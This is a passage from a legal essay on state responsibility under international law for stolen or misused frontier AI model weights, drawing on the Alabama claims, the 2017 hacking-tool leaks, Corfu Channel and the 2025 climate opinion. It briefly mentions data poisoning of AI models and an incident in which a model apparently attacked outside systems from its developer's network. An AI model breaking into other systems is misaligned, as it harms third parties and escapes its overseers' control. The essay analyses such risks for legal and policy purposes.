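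Marques argues that a state that deploys AI in a cyber operation should answer for foreseeable failures, including those an adversary deliberately causes. Techniques such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, are well documented, so they do not break the chain of causation, though a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might. He gives the example of Stuxnet, a malicious program that was reportedly designed for particular industrial control systems and spread well beyond them.

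The argument applies only partly to stolen weights. A state's armed forces act on its behalf, so it is responsible for what they do. A private AI company normally does not act for the state, so its government would be responsible only for its own failure to regulate the company. Ridings (2025) notes in *Due Diligence in International Law* that the International Court of Justice took this approach in its climate opinion, under which a state may be responsible for failing to limit private companies' greenhouse gas emissions. But harm from stolen weights also depends on what the thief does, whereas emissions warm the atmosphere without anyone else intervening.

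American officials have already treated the spread of weights as a danger. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first export controls on the weights of advanced models, and the government rescinded them that May. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, reads the controls as an official finding that national security required limits on where weights go. The United States would struggle to argue later, under any administration, that it could not have foreseen what a stolen copy might do.

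This does not make a government responsible for every foreseeable crime. British courts have dealt with the same problem on a small scale. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief came in and took jewellery. The decorator had to pay because the reason he should have locked the door was to keep thieves out. In the Scottish case *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The owner did not have to pay, because it had not known that young people were breaking in and lighting fires, and the judges were reluctant to make owners guard their buildings against strangers for their neighbours' benefit.

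A foreseeable crime is therefore no excuse once there is a duty to guard against it, but foresight does not create that duty. Anyone relying on the decorator's case against a government would first have to show that international law requires states to protect AI models from theft, and the 2001 Articles are a poor source for that duty because their scope is limited. The cinema case also shows why specific warnings matter. A government that knows intruders have repeatedly got into a developer's network is in a much weaker legal position than one that knows only of a general risk of theft.

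### The *Alabama*

Britain once paid compensation for failing to stop a private company's product from leaving the country and being used by others to do harm. Britain was neutral during the American Civil War, and an 1819 law forbade people from fitting out warships there for foreign powers at war. HISTORY.com's *Alabama claims* (2009) recounts that Confederate agents evaded this law in various ways, most effectively by having a ship built in Britain without guns and arming it elsewhere.

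In 1862 Laird's shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, was building a fast steamer. The American consul in Liverpool collected sworn statements that it was for the Confederate navy, and Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, forwarded them to the foreign secretary. The papers then sat for several days with a government lawyer who was seriously ill. On 29 July his colleagues advised the government to detain the ship, but it sailed that day on a supposed trial trip, with guests on board for show. Near the Azores it met two supply ships from Britain, took on their guns, and became the Confederate warship *Alabama*.

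The *Alabama* alone reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels, according to an introduction to *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*. The Confederate cruisers from British yards destroyed or captured more than 250 merchant ships, and according to HISTORY.com, 700 more moved to foreign flags. The US Navy sank the *Alabama* off Cherbourg in 1864, and after the war the United States demanded compensation from Britain.

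In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and Britain expressed regret for the "escape" of the *Alabama* and the other ships. Britain was careful not to admit that it had broken the law, so the encyclopedia entry *Washington, Treaty of* goes too far when it calls this a confession of wrongdoing. The treaty set out three rules for the arbitrators to apply. First, a neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out a ship in its territory if the government had reasonable ground to believe the ship would make war on a friendly power, and to prevent a ship adapted for war there from leaving. Second, it could not let either side use its ports as a naval base. Third, it had to use due diligence to stop people within its jurisdiction from breaking these rules.

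Britain accepted the rules for the arbitration only and refused to accept them as principles of international law in force when the ships sailed. The Gazette printed this reservation among the arguments in the case. It also printed an argument that none of the rules required a neutral to prevent such acts under all circumstances. That argument was correct, and the tribunal did not hold Britain strictly liable.

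Five arbitrators decided the case at Geneva in September 1872. Britain and the United States each appointed one, and the king of Italy, the president of Switzerland and the emperor of Brazil chose the others. According to the *Decision and Award* in the London Gazette, the tribunal held that a neutral must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure creates for the countries at war. It found that Britain had ignored repeated American warnings about number 290, later named the *Alabama*, and had ordered the ship's detention too late. It also held Britain responsible for a second cruiser, the *Florida*, and for what a third, the *Shenandoah*, did after refitting at Melbourne. It did not hold Britain responsible for several others, including the *Georgia*, where it found no lack of diligence. The tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. The British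 arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign, although he agreed that Britain was at fault over the *Alabama*.

Each of those merchant ships was lost because a Confederate captain chose to attack it, far from Britain and with guns taken on after leaving. The tribunal still held Britain responsible. The treaty rule existed to keep ships like this from going to war, so Britain should have guarded against a captain's decision to make war, much as the decorator should have guarded against the thief. There was good evidence that British action could have worked, because in 1863 the government detained two ironclad warships at the same yard and later bought them for the Royal Navy.

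The United States had also claimed for indirect losses, including higher insurance premiums, the transfer of American ships to the British flag, and the cost of a longer war. In June 1872 the arbitrators announced that international law gave no basis for compensating such losses between nations. On that approach, a country harmed by escaped model weights might recover the cost of a wrecked control system, but not the investment that went elsewhere afterwards.

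The *Alabama* award is good authority that deliberate misuse by others does not always break the link, but it is weak support for a state duty over AI models. The duty in that case came from a treaty and concerned neutrality in wartime, and one of the two parties denied that it had existed before the treaty. In 1907 many states accepted a version of it in a Hague convention on neutral powers in naval war, but again only for ships. Ridings traces how courts later applied the award's standard of care, due diligence, to the protection of foreigners and diplomats, and then to pollution in *Trail Smelter*. The particular rules on warships did not spread to other fields.

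Britain could also act more easily than a government facing the theft of model weights. A steamer takes months to build in public view, and customs officers can board it, whereas weights can be stolen over a network overnight. A government would be closest to Britain's position if another state warned it that hackers were inside a particular developer's network and it spent a week passing the warning between departments.

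### The hacking tools that leaked in 2017

The loss of American hacking tools before the WannaCry attack is a closer factual match, because the dangerous thing was software. The Shadow Brokers, the group that published the EternalBlue code used in WannaCry, had been releasing files from the US National Security Agency since August 2016. The agency has never publicly explained how it lost them. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

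NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it used EternalBlue and other methods to spread through company networks. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it was built to destroy data. It spread far beyond Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall tens of thousands of computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and joined Britain and other allies in blaming the Russian military for NotPetya.

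No state is known to have invoked the no-harm rule against the United States over either attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Vladimir Putin named American intelligence as the source of WannaCry and warned that such tools can harm their makers. Neither man made a legal claim on behalf of an injured country.

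This silence should worry anyone who hopes to bring a claim over escaped weights. A government agency had made EternalBlue, so the United States could not have blamed a private company. The agency knew what the tool could do, and the damage was large and spread across many countries. If states believed that a government must pay when others misuse dangerous software it failed to guard, they had an obvious occasion to say so.

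States had other reasons to keep quiet, however. Many governments have hacking tools of their own and would not want to be liable for losing them. American allies preferred to blame the attackers, and organisations that had not installed Microsoft's fix were partly responsible for their own losses. A claimant would also have needed to prove that the tools came from the agency, which did not officially acknowledge them. The episode is therefore weak evidence that states reject such a duty, though it does not support the view that they accept one.

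### Proof and compensation

Even a state that established a duty to guard model weights might recover no money. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, which Bosnian Serb forces had carried out. Serbia was in breach because it had influence over those forces and had manifestly failed to use it, and Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian action would have stopped the killing. But the Court refused compensation because it could not be sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. A tribunal might similarly find that a government had neglected its duty to guard weights but award no money, because a determined thief could have got past better security.

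The Court has since taken an approach more favorable to a claimant. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri and failed to restrain armed groups there. When the Court fixed reparations in 2022, it required Uganda to show that particular injuries in Ituri had not resulted from that failure. A tribunal might not shift the burden in the same way in an AI case, because an occupying army has far more control over a district than a government normally has over an AI company. But it would have some reason to, because the evidence of how the company guarded the weights would be in the company's files, out of the injured state's reach.

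The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on who bears the loss from hazardous activities would not solve the problem. The Commission drafted them on the understanding that they should have the same scope as the 2001 Articles, so if escaped weights fall outside the Articles, they also fall outside the principles.

If the thief was a foreign intelligence service, the state of origin would want to blame the thief's government, but that may be difficult. Kurosaki points out that a theft of weights causes no immediate damage, because the original model goes on working. France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access to another country's computer systems as a breach of sovereignty. Most Western states find a breach only where there is physical damage, lost function or interference with government functions, and Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in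 cyberspace. The United States has avoided committing itself, which preserves its own freedom to spy but leaves it without a clear legal basis for calling the theft of an American model unlawful.

A government that used a stolen model to black out a city would clearly be responsible for the attack, but that would not necessarily excuse the state that had left the weights unguarded. In the *Corfu Channel* case, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court never decided who had laid them. It held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, and it ordered Albania to pay for all of the damage.

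## Whether the customary no-harm rule reaches beyond the environment

A state that could not show that the 2001 Articles cover escaped model weights could still argue from customary law, which has no physical consequences test. Customary law also has limits, but governments disagree about what they are. The broadest statement of what a state owes its neighbours comes from *Corfu Channel*, the first case between states decided by the International Court of Justice.

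### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland, and its northern end runs through Albanian waters. In May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired on two British cruisers there. Britain maintained that its ships had a right of passage, and on 22 October it sent two cruisers and two destroyers through. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing the *Saumarez*. More than forty sailors died. In November the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 moored mines.

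Britain suspected that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but could not prove it. The Court inferred that Albania must at least have known about them, because Albania had watched the channel closely. Naval experts the Court sent to the coast also concluded that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court later set compensation at about £844,000.

The Court refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens in its territory. But it let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, because a foreign victim cannot investigate there, as long as the inference left no reasonable doubt. A state harmed by stolen weights would be in much the same position, since the proof of what the other government knew would be in its regulators' and intelligence agencies' files. The inference would be harder to draw, however, because a lookout cannot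 see someone copying a file. The claimant would need evidence such as an inspection report, a warning from an ally or an earlier break-in.

The Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines itself. A government that broke into foreign servers to delete a stolen model could expect a similar complaint from the country where the servers were located.

### A duty about wrongful acts

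The Court based Albania's duty to warn on considerations of humanity, the freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It cited no precedent for any of them. Later courts have mostly repeated the obligation about territory, often alongside Trail Smelter, as if the two cases established a single rule.

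The *Corfu Channel* duty concerns a wrongful use of territory, in that case the laying of mines that interfered with Britain's right of passage, whereas the no-harm rule covers lawful activities such as smelting. The *Corfu Channel* duty also begins when a state knows of particular acts, while the no-harm rule begins when there is a risk of significant harm.

A company that trains and stores a model violates no other state's rights, so the *Corfu Channel* duty does not oblige its government to check the company's security. The duty fits better when a thief uses the weights to black out a foreign city, although lawyers disagree about how a private criminal can act against a state's "rights". But the thief may be working from a third country, and so using that country's territory instead. The duty falls most clearly on the state of origin when somebody runs a stolen copy on servers there, or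 when a model attacks foreign systems from inside the company's own network. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face resembled the second situation, but the company itself was slow to notice, so the American government could hardly have known in time to stop it.

It is unclear how much a state has to know. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current study of due diligence, points out in her 2024 proposal for the study, *La diligence due en droit international*, that "knowingly" appears in the English text of the *Corfu Channel* judgment but has no equivalent in the French. Another member of the Commission, Oyarzábal (2026), argues in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* that due diligence has always involved the vigilance of a good government as well as actual notice, and that better technology raises the standard of what a state ought to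 know. That would make it harder for a government to plead ignorance of an attack in progress, but it would not extend the *Corfu Channel* duty to preventing thefts that nobody has yet attempted.

### The climate opinion of 2025

The International Court of Justice used the *Corfu Channel* wording again on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change that the General Assembly had requested. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts treat them as strong evidence of the law. In May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution backing the opinion (allAfrica, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia and four other states voted against it.

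*The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (Mayer, 2026) traces how the Court derived the main duty it found states to owe. The Court started from the *Corfu Channel* obligation and its own 1996 statement that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. It reasoned that the climate system is part of the environment, so the duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate too. The Court also held that the climate treaties had not displaced this customary duty. A state that leaves those treaties, as the United States has decided to do with the Paris Agreement, still owes the duty.

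Several elements of the opinion would suit AI well. The duty arises from a risk of harm, before any harm occurs. A government must adopt appropriate rules for private companies as well as public bodies, monitor compliance, and enforce the rules. It must also actively seek the scientific information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm would be, and take account of precaution where that applies. A government that let AI companies secure their model weights however they liked, and never asked what the models could do, would fall well short of these requirements.

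The Court described the required diligence as "stringent" because climate change threatens every state and the risk is general and urgent. A claimant could make the same argument about a model that might help someone start a pandemic. But the word may add little to the ordinary standard. Ridings told European government lawyers in September 2025 that neither this Court nor the law of the sea tribunal, which had used the same word, had explained what more a stringent standard requires.

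The Court also rejected the argument that a rule developed for neighbours could not apply to a problem with causes all over the world. It accepted that a state can be responsible for climate harm even though many others contributed, and noted that scientists can estimate each country's share of emissions. This answers the possible objection that the victims in an AI claim might live on another continent. It is much less useful for identifying who was responsible. Suppose three companies in three countries had each lost a similar model and an attacker used one of the models. The three governments could not divide the damage by share, because the other two models would have contributed nothing to it.

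### Whether the reasoning extends to other harm

The Court started with a general obligation, applied it to the environment, and then applied it to the climate. AI is not part of the environment in the way that the climate is, so a claimant would need a different argument to get from the general obligation to AI. The Court could also support each step with decades of declarations, treaties and judgments about pollution, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

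Such deduction can also be challenged. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom require evidence of both practice and legal belief, although the Commission's commentary allows some deduction as an aid. Few governments objected when the Court deduced a climate duty from an environmental duty that almost all of them already accepted. More would probably object if a court deduced a duty over software from a sentence in a 1949 judgment about mines.

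In her Cambridge lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) observed that the Court had placed the environmental duty within the no-harm principle of *Corfu Channel* but had not said whether states must also prevent other kinds of harm to one another. She asked whether the Court had allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had treated due diligence only as a standard for judging how well a state meets other obligations.

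A claimant could partly avoid the question by arguing that the harm is environmental. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court described the environment as the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings. An engineered disease that spread through a population or its livestock would fit this description fairly well, and so would a cyberattack that made a chemical plant release toxic gas. The argument would be strained for an attack that locked a hospital's network, and it would fail for fraud. Paragraph 17 of the commentary on the 2001 Articles requires the activity itself to have a physical quality, but the Court has not clearly done so. The customary environmental duty may therefore be a better basis than the Articles for a claim over a pandemic, though no court has applied it to a danger that leaves the country as information.

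Even if the duty extended to AI, a court would struggle to decide what it required. Mayer mainly criticizes the judges for calling for an objective assessment of each state's efforts without providing a method. He thinks they hinted at a workable approach, in which a court would look for signs of diligence, such as whether a government sets long-term goals, adopts policies that match them, assesses the effects of major projects and follows widely accepted standards, even non-binding ones. If a government repeatedly failed to do these things, the court would presume that it was not exercising due diligence unless it could show otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights did something similar in 2024, when it relied on several serious gaps in Switzerland's climate policy to find a violation.

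A court could look for similar signs in an AI case, such as whether the government had set security standards for weights and inspected the companies that hold them. But many of the signs Mayer has in mind come from the climate treaties, and the Court accepted that a state that fully complies with them probably meets most of its customary duty. Neither side in an AI dispute could rely on a treaty in this way. Judge Nolte also warned that courts would be making climate policy if they derived fixed emission cuts from the general duty alone. A government could raise the same objection if a court tried to specify how well its companies must protect their weights.

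### Scholars on cyber operations

Hacking is the closest test of whether the no-harm rule applies outside the environment, because lawyers and governments have argued about it for more than a decade. Dias and Coco think no one has to prove a separate customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace, because general rules apply to new technologies unless states agree otherwise. In their view, the *Corfu Channel* duty, the no-harm rule, human rights law and the law of armed conflict already form a patchwork of protective duties. If they are right, no one has to prove a separate customary rule for AI either.

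There is good support for applying existing rules to new technologies. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to future weapons as well as past ones. But a rule applies to a new technology only as far as its content allows. The ban on attacking civilians applies whatever the weapon, while the reach of a rule about environmental damage depends on what counts as the environment. Anyone arguing that the no-harm rule applies to AI by default must therefore first show that it already covers harm beyond the environment.

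Beatrice Walton, in a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposed treating cyberattacks that fall short of a use of force as transboundary torts. Victims could then claim compensation under the law of cross-border harm, which the rules on force and intervention often fail to provide. Her proposal is attractive for AI because it focuses on the damage rather than on whether the attacker broke another rule. But it concerns state-sponsored attacks, and a company whose model weights are stolen is a victim of the theft, not the sponsor of an attack.

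The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by international experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, includes a due diligence rule close to the one in *Corfu Channel*. Under its Rule 6, a state must not let others use its territory or infrastructure for cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. This would cover a gang running a stolen model on local servers. However, most of the experts thought a state had to act only against operations that were under way or about to begin, and had no general duty to take preventive measures. On that view, a government would not breach the rule merely by allowing poor security at an AI company.

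Some scholars deny that there is a general duty. The British lawyer Neil McDonald argued in 2019 that due diligence is only part of particular obligations and has no independent force. Ridings's proposal cites him among those who dispute due diligence's status as a principle. The proposal also relies on cases outside environmental law, but these show only that due diligence appears in many fields, not that a state owes it in every field. The Court held Iran responsible in 1980 for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran, but treaties on diplomats and consuls already required that protection. In 2005 it found that Uganda had lacked vigilance over looting in the Congo, but Uganda had special duties in Ituri as the occupying power.

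A much-quoted passage from the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928 has a similar weakness. The arbitrator, Max Huber, said that sovereignty over territory brings a duty to protect the rights of other states within it. He meant rights that a foreign state holds inside the territory, for instance on behalf of its citizens there. Model weights that escaped a developer's control would mostly cause harm outside the territory.

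### What governments have said

Governments that accept a binding duty over cyber operations have mostly used the *Corfu Channel* wording. The Netherlands stated in 2019 that due diligence is an obligation in its own right. It applies the duty when another state suffers sufficiently serious consequences, and does not require physical damage. Japan took a similar position in 2021 and added that a victim that cannot prove who launched an attack may still be able to hold the state the attack came from responsible for failing to act. Germany and Costa Rica also accept the duty, as do the African Union and the European Union in common positions published in 2024.

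Several influential governments have not accepted that the customary no-harm rule applies to cyberspace. Israel said in 2020 that it saw voluntary cooperation between states but no general practice based on a sense of legal obligation. New Zealand was not yet convinced that a binding rule existed. It wrote that any such rule should apply only when a state actually knows about malicious activity, and should require only reasonable steps to end it. In 2021 the United States said it had not identified the state practice and legal belief needed to establish a general obligation of due diligence. Britain reached a similar conclusion about cyberspace, partly because states had described the relevant UN commitment as non-binding.

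Counting governments would favour the duty, since the African Union and the European Union together have more than 80 members. But the Court has said that a rule's supporters should include the states it particularly affects. The United States has a good claim to be one of them, because so many leading frontier AI developers are American. A poorer country that could not defend its hospitals against a stolen model could also claim to be particularly affected. A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can stay outside it, and the American statement of 2021 could be the start of such an objection. That would not exempt the United States from a rule that already existed, and it can hardly object to the environmental version after winning Trail Smelter.

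The statements in favour cover less than an AI claimant would need. They mostly concern malicious operations that pass through a state's networks, which the state can stop by shutting down a server or arresting someone. A company storing model weights is doing nothing malicious. Governments have not generally said they accept that the duty to stop attacks from their territory extends to guarding against the loss of tools for such attacks, though that would be a sensible extension.

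### The voluntary norms

The commitment Britain had in mind comes from a 2015 report by a UN group of government experts, which listed eleven voluntary norms for states' use of computer technology. One is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. A second group explained in 2021 that a state with notice of such acts should take reasonable and feasible steps to end them, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. Strictly, only states and some international bodies can commit internationally wrongful acts, so the norm does not clearly cover ordinary criminals.

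The norm is equally weak evidence for and against a legal duty. British officials read it as evidence against one, reasoning that a state would not volunteer to do what it was already obliged to do. But the experts wrote that the norms do not replace or alter states' obligations under international law, and governments often repeat a legal duty in a political document.

Another of the eleven norms, which asks states to try to prevent the proliferation of malicious digital tools and techniques, comes closer to covering weight escape. A frontier model is a general-purpose product with some dangerous uses, so it is not a malicious tool in the ordinary sense, but a stolen copy retrained for hacking would be. A court that adopted Mayer's method could treat a government's failure to follow this norm as one sign of poor diligence, but it would first need to find the underlying duty.

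A later working group on the subject, open to all UN members, met from 2021 to 2025. Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory in Geneva, reported that near the end the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence and state responsibility. The chair, Ambassador Gafoor of Singapore, called a later text a finely balanced package and asked for only small changes. Digital Watch reported that Tunisia, speaking for the Arab Group, regretted the removal of separate sections on international law.

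The group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, and a permanent UN mechanism has taken over its work. Supporters of a binding duty had four years in a forum of every government, but did not get their view into an agreed text. A claimant therefore cannot cite the outcome as evidence of general agreement. The outcome does not disprove the duty either, since any determined minority can block a consensus.

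### The Commission's new study

The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. It added due diligence to its programme of work in May 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the study. Her proposal lists AI development, space law and global health as new areas where due diligence is relevant. Its discussion of the topic's scope contains nothing more about AI, and the reference to AI has no footnote, unlike the one to global health. The mention shows that the Commission's members had AI in mind when they took up the subject, but not that they think a duty already applies to it.

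The scope of the study is more promising for a claimant. Ridings treats the *Corfu Channel* duty as the core of the topic and says it protects other states' legally protected "rights and interests", although the Court mentioned only rights. She notes that the Commission has never fully examined due diligence as a separate obligation covering more than environmental harm. Quentin-Baxter first intended to study all activities in a state's territory that cause harm, but the Commission later confined that earlier project to the physical environment. The new study could therefore return to questions that the 2001 Articles left out.

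It will still leave gaps, since the proposal excludes companies' own duties. It also generally leaves aside causation and compensation because those belong to the law of state responsibility, though a state harmed by stolen weights would need answers on both. The questions Ridings does want to examine include whether due diligence requires a minimum level of risk or harm, and how much a state must have been able to foresee.

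Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the history of due diligence since the late nineteenth century and identifies questions for later reports. When the Commission discussed it in July, Oyarzábal praised the report but wanted it to separate three ideas that courts and governments often confuse. He treats the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its version for environmental law, which includes a threshold of significant harm and environmental impact assessments. Due diligence, in his view, is the standard for judging whether a state has complied with the prevention principle.

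This would help an AI claim in one respect, because if prevention is only the environmental branch of a broader rule, its limits need not apply to the rest. Several states argued before the Court in the climate case that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and has no threshold of significance. Oyarzábal told the Commission that, if they were right, it must explain how its new work fits with the 2001 Articles. But his scheme attaches due diligence to the environmental branch and does not specify what standard would apply elsewhere. He also warned that applying rules from environmental law to everything could distort them.

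Whether a duty is classed as due diligence or prevention affects when a state breaches it. Ridings's proposal cites James Crawford's view that a state can breach a duty of due diligence by doing nothing, whether or not harm follows, but breaches a duty of prevention only if the event happens. That conflicts with Brunnée's reading of the climate opinion, in which neglecting precautions is enough for a breach. On Crawford's view, a country worried about poor security at a foreign AI company could complain before a theft led to damage only if it could show a duty of due diligence.

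Earlier attempts to find common ground had limited success. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, tried to determine whether due diligence means the same thing in different fields (French and Stephens, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, 2014). Oyarzábal says the Association ended the group because it lacked a workable method for comparing the fields.

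Governments have had a chance to comment on the Commission's work in the Sixth Committee, whose *Report of the International Law Commission* page lists meetings on it from 26 to 28 October 2026. Penelope Ridings' *International Law Commission*, a page about her work there, says states have also been asked for examples of their practice for her second report. Their replies will themselves be evidence of custom, so a government that wants the no-harm rule to cover escaped weights could easily say so in its reply.

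### The best argument from custom

The best argument from customary law starts from the premise that every state must take reasonable care not to let activities under its control cause significant harm to other states, whatever form the harm takes. The Court's reliance on *Corfu Channel* suggests that the environmental duty is one application of this duty. The general duty arises when a serious risk becomes foreseeable, and it requires governments to regulate private companies. The theft and misuse of frontier models is already a foreseeable risk. A government that has the means to reduce that risk by requiring better security, but does nothing, has failed to take reasonable care.

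The premise about foreseeable risk is fairly safe, and so is the one about regulating companies, at least once a duty exists. The first premise is the weakest because it combines the breadth of *Corfu Channel* with the early timing of environmental law, and neither rule has both.

| Rule | When it begins | What harm it covers | Does it require good security before a theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* duty | When a state knows, or perhaps should know, of wrongful acts from its territory | Any violation of another state's rights | No |
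| Environmental duty of prevention | When there is a risk of significant harm | Harm to the environment | Perhaps, if the feared harm is environmental |
| General no-harm rule, if it exists | When there is a risk of significant harm | Any significant harm to another state | Yes |

A court could combine the *Corfu Channel* duty with the early timing of the environmental duty. The environmental duty grew out of *Corfu Channel* and acquired its early timing as it developed, and there is no obvious reason of principle why a state should have to prevent foreseeable deaths from smoke but not from stolen software. That is a strong argument about what the law should be, but there are objections to it as an account of current law. The United States and Britain have doubts, there is no agreed UN text, and the states that suffered from WannaCry and NotPetya stayed silent. A court that followed state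 practice closely would probably reject the combined rule, at least against a government that had no specific warning.

Narrower claims are more likely to succeed. If a government learned that criminals were running a stolen model on servers in its territory to attack another country, the *Corfu Channel* duty would require it to act, and even New Zealand's cautious version would probably require reasonable steps. It is less clear whether a government that learned of a theft would have to warn other states. Albania had to warn ships about mines in its own waters, whereas stolen weights may already be abroad. But Albania had this duty because it knew of a deadly danger and other states did not, and the same would be true of a government that kept quiet about a stolen model capable of shutting down their power grids.

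## What the 2001 Articles would require if they applied

Even if a tribunal held that the 2001 Articles cover frontier AI development, it might find their duties hard to apply. Articles 6 to 14 set out a procedure much like those in treaties on shared rivers and industrial plants. A government authorises a specific project at a specific site and consults neighbouring states. Suppose that the Articles apply and bind the United States, and that an American company plans to train a model called Heron. The company expects Heron to be unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations and waterworks, and intends to keep the weights private and sell access.

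### Authorization

Under Article 6, the company would need the American government's permission before it started. A state can choose what form that permission takes. The duty suits frontier training fairly well, because few companies can afford the training and they need large data centres, so a government can identify them.

The United States already does something similar, though officially it has no licensing system. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that called for a voluntary framework. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it is not intended to authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the government banned foreign nationals from using two new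 Anthropic models, and Anthropic paused both for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and reportedly received clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute.

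Such a system might satisfy Article 6 if it became compulsory. But it controls release, and a thief could take Heron's weights months earlier, during training or testing. An authorization meant to prevent weight escape would have to come before training.

The company would also need permission for any major change that might increase the risk or alter its nature. The International Law Commission gave as examples extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Further training on cyberattacks would probably need permission, and so would moving the weights to a less secure data centre. A change to Heron's tone of voice would not, because it does not affect the risk to other countries, so the government would not have to review every adjustment the company makes. Models that the company already held when the United States accepted the Articles would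 need authorization too, after a reasonable transition.

The government would have to act if the company broke the terms, and withdraw permission if necessary. Anthropic's pause suggests that a company can stop serving a model very quickly. But the weights stay on its drives, so to stop storing them it would have to delete every copy.

### Assessment

Article 7 requires the government to base its decision on an assessment of the harm that Heron might do abroad. The company could carry out the assessment itself under official guidelines, but the Commission presumed that the state would name an authority to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

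Before training, the company could only extrapolate from smaller models, and it might miss an ability that appears only in the full one. It would be sensible to forecast the model's abilities before training, test unfinished versions during it, and assess the finished model before serving it. The Articles allow this because the duty of prevention continues throughout the activity. The Commission cites the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on cross-border environmental assessment, as a detailed model. The Convention requires assessors to identify gaps in their knowledge and describe reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead. For Heron, one alternative might be a version with less training on industrial software.

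An American assessment could also overlook foreign victims. The White House order calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and for sharing defensive tools with American hospitals, banks and utilities. Heron might pose little danger to an American waterworks that had used those tools to fix its software, but great danger to a foreign one still running the unfixed version. Article 7 would require the assessor to consider the danger to the foreign waterworks.

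Article 8 would also require the government to notify other countries about Heron, but only if the assessment indicated a risk of significant harm. In the 2015 river cases that Pemmaraju describes, the International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua did not have to notify Costa Rica of its dredging, because the dredging carried no such risk. However, it found Costa Rica in breach for building a road without an assessment. A government that wanted to avoid the later steps would therefore have a reason to accept a low estimate of the risk, but it could not safely skip the assessment.

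### Notification and the six-month wait

If the assessment showed a risk, the United States would have to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information on which the assessment was based. It would then have to wait up to six months for their replies before authorising Heron.

A thief could use Heron against a waterworks in almost any country, so nearly every state is likely to be affected. Advitiya Pathak, a law student, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026) that Article 8 was designed for identifiable neighbours who face harm by a known route. In the Pulp Mills case, for example, Uruguay had to notify only Argentina.

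Notifying so many states would be clumsy but possible. The Commission left governments free to choose how to inform others, and suggested using international organisations for later exchanges of information when many states are involved. The United States could send a general notice to every government through such an organisation, and more detail to those whose utilities use the software that Heron can break. The Institute of International Law included notification and consultation in its resolution on areas such as the high seas, where there is no single neighbour to notify. Pathak also relies on the 2025 climate opinion, in which the Court called notification and consultation "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate. Pathak reads this as a duty owed to the international community as a whole. Other scholars read the passage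 more narrowly, and it concerns only the climate, but it suggests that a court would not drop the duty just because everyone is exposed.

A more troubling problem is that one of the states entitled to notice may also be the most likely to steal the model's weights. Article 8 requires sharing raw data as well as analysis. For Heron, that could include records of the flaws it found in real control systems and a review of how an intruder might reach the weights. A foreign intelligence service could use both. Companies are already wary of requests for access. Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026) describes a report that Anthropic refused to give a government-affiliated institute access to its Mythos model.

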